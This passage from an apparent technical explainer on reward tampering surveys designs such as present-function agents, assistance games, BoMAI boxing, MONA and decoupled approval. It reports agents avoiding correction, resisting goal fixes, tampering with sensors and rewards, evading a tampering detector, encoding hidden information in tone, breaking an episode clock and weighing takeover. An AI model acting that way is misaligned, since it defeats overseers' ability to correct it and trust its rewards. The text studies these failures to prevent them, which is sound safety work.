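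Write R(sₜ; θₜ) for the reward at step t, where sₜ is the state of the world and θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. An agent choosing an action at step k could then maximise either of two totals:

standard agent: R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

present-function agent: R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

Only the subscript on θ differs. The standard agent can raise its total by changing later reward functions, but the present-function agent can't, because θₖ is already fixed when it acts. If the warehouse agent considers rewriting its program to return 1 for every picture, it predicts empty shelves, scores them with its current program and gets 0. Overwriting the memory cell gains nothing either, because the agent scores its plans by running the program on the states it predicts, without using the cell's future value.

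In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the reward function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. The two ways of scoring give these rewards per step:

| What the agent does | Scored by the function then in force | Scored by the starting function |
|---|---|---|
| Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | 3 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and collects only the rocks | 2 | 2 |
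| Visits the user and collects only the diamond | 1 | −1 |

Stepping on the diamond switch now lowers the score from 2 to 1, so the agent no longer has a reason to do it. But the result the user wants now scores −1. An agent that foresees how visiting the user would change its later behaviour therefore walks around the user, keeps its faulty reward function and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the change of aims from one step to the next. It has a reason to protect its reward function, because a later version of itself with a different function would undo its work.

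Another design, the "TI-ignoring" agent, plans as if it will always use its present reward function. It expects to collect rocks at 2 a step whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches. It takes the direct route, which leads past the user, and the user corrects the function. At the next step the agent plans with the corrected function and gathers the diamond as intended.

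The second agent behaves well because it is wrong about its own future. It doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't seek it either. If the user stood in a far corner of the board, the agent would go on collecting rocks. It also has no reason to guard against damage. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar agent that overlooks the effects of rewriting itself, and finds that it is indifferent between all possible rewrites, including ones that would wreck it.

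The same paper proves that an agent that does foresee these effects will make only changes to itself that are harmless by its original goal, even if it can rewrite anything about itself at any time. For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that every position satisfies. It will not use the bug, because if it did, its future self would play worse chess. However, such an agent will also resist designers who want to fix a mistake in its goal, and it may switch off its own learning or exploration if these lower its expected score.

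Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers who expect to have made mistakes should prefer the agent that ignores changes. Q-learning, a common method that values each action as if the best available actions will follow, may already behave like that agent. SARSA, a close relative that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be closer to the agent that protects its reward function.

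Both versions require that nothing else in the world reacts to the agent's reward function. If the supervisor could read the warehouse agent's code, for example, the agent might edit its reward function to look more cooperative. The function must also score the state of the world, not its own settings. For the agent that foresees changes, the function must also reveal nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to see how the user reacts.

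### Learning the intended reward from evidence

The agent could instead treat the right reward function as a fact that it doesn't yet know. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches what a person does and works out which reward function would explain it. A later version puts the program and the person in the same environment, working towards a shared reward that only the person knows. Researchers first called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and now usually call it an assistance game. If θ* stands for the intended reward function, the agent maximises

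expected value of R(sₖ₊₁; θ*) + R(sₖ₊₂; θ*) + …

where the expectation covers every θ* that the evidence leaves open. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Nothing the agent does to the computer in the back office can change θ*, because what the company wants doesn't depend on what the computer stores. If the agent corrupts the supervisor's marks, it only loses information about a quantity it is trying to maximise.

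In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are good, and collects the diamond. Unlike the agent that ignores changes, it has a reason to seek correction. If someone added an adviser that the agent knew was unreliable, the agent would not change its mind because of what the adviser said.

Under assumptions like those for the present-function agent, the only reason left to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might get more information by interrogating the user by force.

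The greater difficulty lies in the likelihood, the rule for how probable each piece of evidence would be under each possible θ*. Suppose the warehouse agent gives a 10% chance that the company wants parcels sorted by colour, which happens to be easy. A supervisor who wanted this would write "sort by colour" 95% of the time, and one who didn't would write it by mistake 5% of the time. When the message arrives, the probability should rise to

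(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 68%

But if the agent wrote the message itself, the message would have appeared whatever the supervisor wanted, so the probability should stay at 10%. An agent whose likelihood function accounts only for honest messages would raise the probability to 68% in both cases. If it could foresee this, it would have a reason to forge the message.

The designers have to supply the right likelihood, because the agent never observes θ* and so can't check its guesses against it, however much data it collects. A common choice is to assume that people are roughly rational, so that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't describe corrupted data, since a forged message needn't resemble anything a rational person would write.

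The assumption about people also affects how the agent interprets genuine evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot learns from an action in an assistance game depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If the designers assume the wrong policy, the agent may dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative and carry on. It would then be as hard to correct as the agent that walked around the user, though for a different reason.

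### The reward function that would have existed

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* suggests another approach, which it illustrates with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in the envelope an hour from now can write one itself. We can instead tell it to maximise the function that someone *would have* written if we had never switched it on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about what the person would have written.

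To make this precise, the designers choose a fixed safe policy, some dull course of action that is unlikely to influence anyone. The agent then maximises

R(sₖ₊₁; θ̃ₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θ̃ₖ₊₂) + …

where θ̃ₜ is the reward function that would have been in force at step t if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start. The states are the real ones, so the agent is free to act as it likes, but it can't influence the function that scores them. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that its function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

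The same paper tests the idea in the small world described earlier, where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker, which pays 10, or a doctor, which pays 1. Each step takes away 0.1. The safe policy is to ask the mother, so the paper treats her answer as the correct one. An ordinary learner, which adopts whatever answer it hears first, does badly in instructive ways:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
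|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear "banker", then walks back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first two rows, the agent knows in advance what its parents would say. It walks to the mother anyway because its reward function isn't fixed until it hears the answer. When both would say "doctor", it avoids them, since an agent that has asked neither parent gives the banker's reward half weight, and half of 10 is more than 1. The counterfactual learner goes straight to the right square in both cases.

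This design needs no likelihood for corrupted evidence, but it does need an accurate model of how the user's choices depend on the agent's actions. The agent can learn that model only if the same causes operate in the real world and the imagined one. It may also ignore corrections that matter. For example, if the safe policy is to leave the robots parked, and the supervisor later objects that they are blocking the fire exit, the agent can ignore the objection because nobody would have made it if the robots had stayed parked.

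According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. To rule out steering, designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns its reward function by one of these methods but ignores the possibility that someone will change the method. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no reason to interfere.

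### Scoring a model of the world instead of the camera

So far the reward function has scored the true state of the world. The warehouse program, however, scores only camera pictures of the shelves. A present-function agent can still tape a photograph over the camera, because today's program would give the photograph a 1.

In principle, a reward function could prevent tampering by depending on everything the agent has done and seen. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, it could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops, which delivers the real diamond. But a designer who could write that function could program the route directly, without using a reward function.

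Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and its utility function scores the state of that model. A utility function is like a reward function, except that the agent applies it itself. In one of his examples, the agent can see a switch that stays in position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can also overwrite its own view of the switch, a simple form of delusion box.

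The agent leaves the box off because it scores higher by watching the switch. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box, it soon loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. Faking the view doesn't help, because the score depends on the switch's position according to the model, and the agent knows from the model that the box affects only what it sees.

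Hibbard presents two such examples and no general proof. He also notes an exception. If the environment is completely predictable, an agent that has learned it no longer needs to observe it, and so has no reason, on this argument, to keep its observations accurate.

The designers must also write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function will be connected to. A description such as "the switch you can see" is easy to match to part of the model when the world has only a handful of variables. Hibbard gives a more realistic example, in which utility is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. The agent must then find both John Smith and his health in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

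Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to the gridworld with fake diamonds by feeding the agent's beliefs into its reward function. The agent starts with a clear view and knows where the real diamond is. Taping a fake one to its lens doesn't change that belief, so the agent earns nothing by doing it and has to move the real diamond instead. Because the agent can clear its lens again, a model that predicts its future views has to keep track of the real diamond even while the fakes hide it.

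This works only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. One model might record 90% confidence in a delivery as (0.9, 0.1) and a later one as (0.1, 0.9), which the reward function would read backwards. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop its model from changing, even when the change would make it more accurate. Ignoring such changes removes that reason, but the agent's designers must still update the reward function to match the model.

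### A constraint on the agent's beliefs

Designers use reward because writing a utility function by hand is hard. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that utility rather than the reward. The design is meant to keep the convenience of reward while removing the incentive to seize it.

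This change alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A drawn-out, neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show 1. It would then treat the reading as proof that losing is worth +1, and by that standard the plan beats staying in the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further restrictions their agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser.

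Their remedy is to forbid some actions. For every state s that an action might lead to, the agent compares two probabilities:

- B(r | s) is the chance that it will actually observe the reward r, taking into account anything it has done to its sensor.
- C(r | s) is the chance of r if the reward honestly reports the utility of that state, given what the agent currently believes about utilities.

The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every possible r. After losing with a fixed sensor, it is certain it will observe a 1, but an honest report would be 1 only a third of the time, so it can't take that action. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed and is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent stays there.

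The paper proves that under this constraint the observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, which becomes expected utility according to its current beliefs. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't expect, before it acts, that an action will shift its beliefs in a particular direction. For example, opening the fridge may tell us whether there is milk, but deciding to open it shouldn't change how likely we think that is. The designers also don't have to list the ways of tampering or find the sensor in the agent's internal code, which would be very difficult with a neural network.

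The constraint does not rule out all tampering. In the neutral position, where an honest reward is certain to be 0, the agent could jam its sensor at 0 and the two probabilities would still match. Everitt and Hutter answer that the agent would have no reason to do this, and that tampering rarely happens by accident.

The mathematics was checked on a toy problem with 20 states, in which the sensor could be accurate, inverted, or stuck at the lowest or highest reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

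The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and longer sequences may be less safe. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it gains by losing. The reversal doesn't change which colour it expects to favour, because the chance of each is still one half. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward and loses on purpose. Keeping the agent's expected belief the same therefore isn't always enough to prevent manipulation.

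The prior can also cause trouble. The agent may consider a utility function that values whatever the sensor shows. This function fits every reward the agent could observe, tampered with or not, so no evidence will count against it. It is much the same as Cohen's proximal model, and the agent will act on it unless the designers give it a very low probability from the start. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose the prior.

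### Finding something uncorrupted to start from

Everitt and Hutter suggest inferring the prior from a few states where the designers are sure the sensor is honest. In their toy problem, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten utility functions. In practice, designers might run the agent in situations where they are confident it can't tamper.

The other designs need similar help. The present-function agent needs a good function to begin with, the direct learner needs to know which messages are genuine, and the counterfactual learner needs a policy that really is safe. None of them can tell from corrupted evidence alone that it is corrupted. This is less demanding than securing the reward process forever, since the designers may need trustworthy evidence only at the beginning. But that initial evidence has to be sound, because an agent that starts from bad evidence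 may then protect its mistake.

### From idealised agents to neural networks

The formal agents maximise the objective their designers write down, but a neural network trained with reward may learn to pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues say they analyse only the objective that training sets, not whether a trained model will adopt it. Their results are therefore most relevant to systems with an explicit planner and a separate reward function.

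*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds such a system from neural networks. The agent learns from a store of past experiences and decides which new ones to add. When a reward differs noticeably from what its reward model predicted, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies' behaviour using its current reward model and its current estimate of later rewards. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

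This is a version of judging future selves by present standards. If the warehouse agent accidentally pressed the button once, it would predict that learning from the experience would make it press the button and neglect the parcels. It would discard the memory because that change would be worse by its present standards.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on their own version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. Rocks normally give −1 per step, but a switch raises their observed reward to +10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the new agent did about as well as one trained on the intended reward. The results were similar in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one robot task, the arm could earn a one-off bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 frames, and the new agent didn't learn to collect it.

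However, in the gridworlds, the researchers first trained the agent in a safe copy with no switch or other exploit, so that its reward model learned from clean data. In one of those worlds, 300 steps of this training were enough for every run to avoid the exploit, but without any, the agent used the exploit like an ordinary learner. When the researchers removed the check on new experiences and froze the reward model after the clean training, the agent still matched the one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. The check was needed in the other two, where the frozen model contained errors.

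In the tomato-watering environment, the method worked only when the researchers also supplied an environment model that the bucket couldn't distort. This fits Hibbard's argument, since a learner that treats the view through the bucket as accurate can't tell watered plants from dry ones. The reward model can also learn the wrong objective from accurate data. If the designers reward a racing boat for hitting targets, its current reward model will already favour circling through them, and the check will allow that behaviour.

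Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates of intended reward are never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience can lower the agent's true total by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it. The guarantee applies to each experience separately, so small losses could add up over a long training run. It also assumes that the agent already estimates the intended reward fairly well, which is much of what the designers were trying to achieve. The checking made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

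Their gridworld had a switch but no user offering corrections, so the test doesn't show how the agent would respond to a correction. The agent's rule resembles the one used by the agent that foresees changes, and would presumably make it discard unwelcome corrections as well as exploits. The paper does warn that an agent that starts with bad standards may entrench them.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did the same for assistance games, which had previously involved about ten possible goals. Their assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. One neural network predicts the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. The researchers first tested it with a simulated builder on houses it hadn't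 seen in training:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Blocks the builder had to place or break |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6% | 203 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 |

The assistant also reduced the work for real people, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. A direct learner should treat a correction this way, as information about what to do elsewhere.

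However, the experiment doesn't test tampering. The assistant could only move and place or break blocks, so it couldn't forge the builder's actions. During training, the simulator knew the right house and calculated the reward from it. The results also depend on a good model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best model combined imitation of human players with planning.

They hope to train language models in a similar way, instead of training them on human ratings, as is done today. This would be harder because a chatbot can influence what its user says next. Its model of people would have to distinguish a user who has explained what they want from one it has talked into wanting something easier to provide.

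## Keeping the reward out of reach and limiting how hard the agent optimises

The designs in the last chapter change what an agent maximises, and each needs something uncorrupted to start from. Designers can instead leave the agent seeking reward but make seizing it impossible, of no benefit to the agent, or very unlikely to occur to it. In a 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues consider several ways of doing this, including myopia, imitation, quantilisation and risk aversion, and raise concerns about all of them. Every method gives up some of what a reward maximiser could do, and some weaken the agent's interest in computing power more than others.

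### A sealed room

Suppose the warehouse company puts the agent's computer in a sealed room with the supervisor. The agent can only print text on a screen. The supervisor reads it, types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. When he presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. He then leaves and uses the agent's advice to run the warehouse.

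Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call an agent in this arrangement BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It maximises only the reward of its current episode. Even if it knew how to persuade the supervisor to rent a thousand processors for it after he leaves, it would gain nothing from doing so, because by then it would already have received all the reward it was trying to get.

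BoMAI can still learn from all its past episodes, because limiting how far ahead an agent seeks reward doesn't limit how much of its history it can learn from. It sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot. Cohen and colleagues prove that it relies on the mentor less and less, and that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but don't prove this.

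### What the box and the agent's beliefs must guarantee

After an episode ends, its rewards are still stored in a computer's memory. The agent might suspect that its true reward is whatever that memory ends up holding, and trick the supervisor into starting a process that alters the memory after he has left. This suspicion is another version of Cohen's proximal model, and the agent's experience can't rule it out if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

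Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the reward should need more memory than one in which only the room does, because it has to keep track of those events, while the other can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1, much as each extra bit of program length halves the weight in AIXI.

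They prove that as β approaches 0, the chance that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. For the early period, they argue informally that the agent will learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knows enough about the outside world to plan there. No computer could run BoMAI as they define it, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds.

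The physical box has to block every way information could leave the room. It also has to end the episode on time. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen pointed out that an agent that cares only about the next hour or so might break the clock that ends its episode. Breaking the clock could be much quicker than taking over the world, so designers should choose an episode too short for the agent to do it.

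Inside the room, the agent can still flatter or deceive the supervisor to get reward. Cohen considers this a tolerable failure because the designers survive it and can keep adjusting the system until it works. He and his co-authors worry more about blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets full reward. They argue that the agent can affect the outside world only through the supervisor, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. This is a good answer as long as the supervisor resists the pressure and can tell which of his later actions would serve the agent.

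This safety measure greatly limits how the company can use the agent. The agent can't direct the robots itself, and its advice is useful only if the supervisor understands it well enough to act on it. But the agent has no incentive to gather processors outside the room. It would still have an incentive to gain any processors it could use before the door opened, but the company decides how many of those there are.

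### Rewarding one step at a time

Google DeepMind has tested a less restrictive kind of myopia that needs no sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the score of its next step:

score = immediate reward + approval

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to optimise only one step ahead. The approval for each step is an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later.

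Suppose a robot tapes a photograph of a full shelf over the camera. This earns nothing at first, but the warehouse agent then gets a reward of 1 at each of the next 100 steps. Ordinary training credits the taping for those later rewards. Under MONA, the taping gets only the supervisor's approval, which will be low because he sees no use in covering a camera. He can disapprove without realising that the taping is the first half of a cheat, whereas a developer who penalises cheating has to recognise it first.

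Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control the reward or approval for later steps. It does have an incentive to control them for its present step, so it may still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now. The overseer must also be independent of the agent, because a model that writes its own approval could inflate it, as Africa and Ting's self-grading models did.

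### What happened in the MONA experiments

Two of the experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on tasks with two steps. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests, thorough or not, and then for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

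In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

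The third experiment was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, but the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push both boxes in and get a reward of 2. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so blocking the camera is worthwhile if it adds fewer than 100 steps. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, as the researchers intended. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

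This supports the theory's prediction that far-sighted agents have more reason to tamper, but the gridworld is very simple, and the experiments with language models compared only planning horizons of one and two steps. When the researchers added errors to the approval signal, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, some planning horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to cheat.

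### Where one-step training fails

Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, even though an overseer might reasonably want to see how it turned out first. Once approval depends on results, the agent can again earn credit for a trick that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten application, then using the result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the frozen copy acted on it.

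MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that just lists the answers its tests expect. The designers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes harder as agents get more capable. Looking only one step ahead doesn't help if one command is enough to take over the grader. A model that has picked up aims of its own may also still pursue them over many steps, because MONA only stops training from encouraging such plans.

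The agent also loses good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. The case for MONA is stronger now, because the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident attempted the kind of many-step cheating it is designed to discourage.

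MONA also weakens the motive to gather computing power, because the agent gets credit for renting processors only if they help immediately or the overseer expects them to help later. The agent gets no credit for building up a reserve just in case, unless the overseer approves.

### Asking about a different action

An agent can still corrupt the approval for its current step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the agent choose two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training then uses that score to adjust the agent.

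Suppose the warehouse agent can either deliver a parcel or flip a switch that adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor enters. He gives 1 for delivering and 0 for flipping the switch. If the agent picks each action half the time, it receives these average scores:

| Action the supervisor scores | Agent asks about the action it takes | Agent asks about a separately chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a parcel | 1 | 1 + (½ × 10) = 6 |
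| Flip the switch | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + (½ × 10) = 5 |

In the middle column, the switch scores much higher than delivering. In the last column, the switch raises both scores by the same amount, so delivering still scores 1 higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that with policy-gradient training, the average update is then the same as it would be without tampering.

The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to the score whichever action the supervisor is scoring. This isn't true of what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own scores. Suppose the switch adds 10 only when the supervisor is scoring the act of flipping it. If the agent flips the switch with probability p, flipping scores 10p on average, which is more than the 1 for delivering if p is above 0.1. An agent that rarely flips the switch will therefore learn to leave it alone, but one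 that already flips it often will learn to flip it more. Uesato and colleagues suspect the guarantee could still hold if such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

### Throwing the reward across the room

The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built for studying tampering. The distance between two blocks stores the reward, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later one.

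The agent's task was to collect apples. Small ones were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the blocks' reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
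| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so it probably bumped into them sometimes. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to the same level. Most of the improvement, from 78% to 18%, came from switching to approval and looking only one step ahead. The agent with ordinary approval tampered when it happened to meet the blocks on its way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. In a second pair of agents, which used Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

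The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector caught nearly all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiments used unrealistically good approval, from a neural network that had already learned the task with a secure reward. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could score. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, without seeing what they lead to. The agent loses its motive to gather processors because it looks only one step ahead, not because of decoupling, and a supervisor who approves too readily of buying hardware will still train it to do so.

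### Copying people, and doing somewhat better

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and then does it. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would be happiest if developers ignored his own designs and used only imitation. No human has taken over the world, so an imitator that did would be making an obvious mistake. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that a myopic imitator would never imitate badly now to make its job easier later, for example by giving someone a simple plan so that copying them as they carry it out would be easier. But the post warns that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. The main drawback is that an imitator performs only about as well as the people it copies. It will also gather about as much computing power as they would, which could be a lot if they run data centres.

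Jessica Taylor's proposal, quantilisation, lets an agent do better than the people it copies without letting it do just anything. It follows this rule:

1. Estimate how likely a person would be to choose each possible plan.
2. Rank the plans by expected reward.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by how likely the person would be to choose them.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

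With q at 0.1, the agent acts as the person would on the best tenth of their days. The agent is at most 1/q times as likely as the person to choose any given plan. If a person would seize the reward button once in a million attempts, an agent with q at 0.01 will seize it at most once in 10,000, however much reward the button offers. The rule has to apply to whole plans, because applying it separately to each of five steps could make a sequence of actions 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely.

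Cohen worries that the agent has only a learned model of the person. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may give a one-in-a-million chance to something no human would do, because it can't rule that action out. If q is one in a trillion, that action alone is more than enough to fill the best fraction, and the agent is back to ordinary maximising. He thinks designers might avoid this with an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for a demonstration when it is unsure. Such an imitator would interrupt people more often, especially in new situations, where they most want help.

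A quantiliser acquires processors mainly in the ways people already do. It might often buy hardware at a good price, but it would seldom break into a data centre unless such break-ins were fairly common in its model of human behaviour.

### Penalties for straying

Developers commonly use a softer version of the same idea when they train language models with reward. They start from a trusted policy, such as a model that imitates human writing, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. With the usual penalty, the best policy gives each plan a probability proportional to

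trusted probability × e^(reward/λ)

where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. A large λ keeps the agent close to the trusted policy, and a small one lets it chase reward.

Suppose the trusted policy is a million times as likely to deliver parcels as to seize the button. If delivering earns a reward of 0.7 and seizing the button earns 1, the agent becomes more likely to seize the button than to deliver only when λ falls below about 0.02. But if the agent adds up reward with a discount factor of 0.9999, delivering is worth 7,000 and a secure button 10,000, so λ must be above about 217 to keep delivery more likely. A penalty that works well for short tasks may therefore do almost nothing for an agent that looks far ahead. If the agent could write any number it liked into its memory cell, it could outweigh any fixed penalty, unless the trusted policy gave seizing the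 button zero probability. Quantilisation doesn't have this weakness, because its limit doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

A strong penalty also rules out much useful behaviour that the trusted policy would rarely try. It discourages the agent from gathering processors in the same way, but only to the extent that the trusted policy wouldn't gather them.

### Preferring the safe option

Cohen designed an agent that judges each plan by its worst plausible result. Suppose three models of the world fit the agent's experience, and they predict rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for seizing the button and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 for delivering parcels. The agent delivers the parcels, because the lowest prediction for delivering is 0.6 and the lowest for seizing the button is 0. This caution could stop the agent from acting at all, so when every plan looks bad, it asks a mentor to act. It gradually learns that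 the kinds of things the mentor does are safe.

The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen expects it to do better, since it could draw confident conclusions from its extensive experience of ordinary behaviour. But the more models the agent takes seriously, the less it will try anything new, so designers must trade originality for safety. The same caution would discourage it from acquiring computing power in unfamiliar ways.

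Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that developers train an AI to value each additional unit of resources less than the last, so that it would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. If such an AI turned out to have bad aims, it might accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion. Forethought also suggests paying AIs to reveal that they are misaligned. Forethought is cautiously optimistic that the training would work, because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

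The far-sighted warehouse agent needed a 70% chance of success for a takeover to be worth attempting. If it valued the square root of its total reward rather than the total itself, honest work would be worth 83.7 and a successful takeover 100, so the threshold would rise to about 84%. This makes a reckless attempt less likely but doesn't restrain an agent that is nearly certain to win.

Risk aversion has a mixed effect on an agent's incentive to gather computing power. Each extra processor is worth less to a risk-averse agent, but such an agent also has more reason to protect what it already has. If it could gather processors safely and use them to protect its reward, risk aversion might encourage it to do so.

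### Putting a reward-seeker to work

The methods described so far are meant to prevent an agent from wanting to seize its reward. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, considers what happens if developers make an AI want a reward button pressed and then offer to press it in exchange for work. He calls this a terrible plan but thinks people will be tempted to try it.

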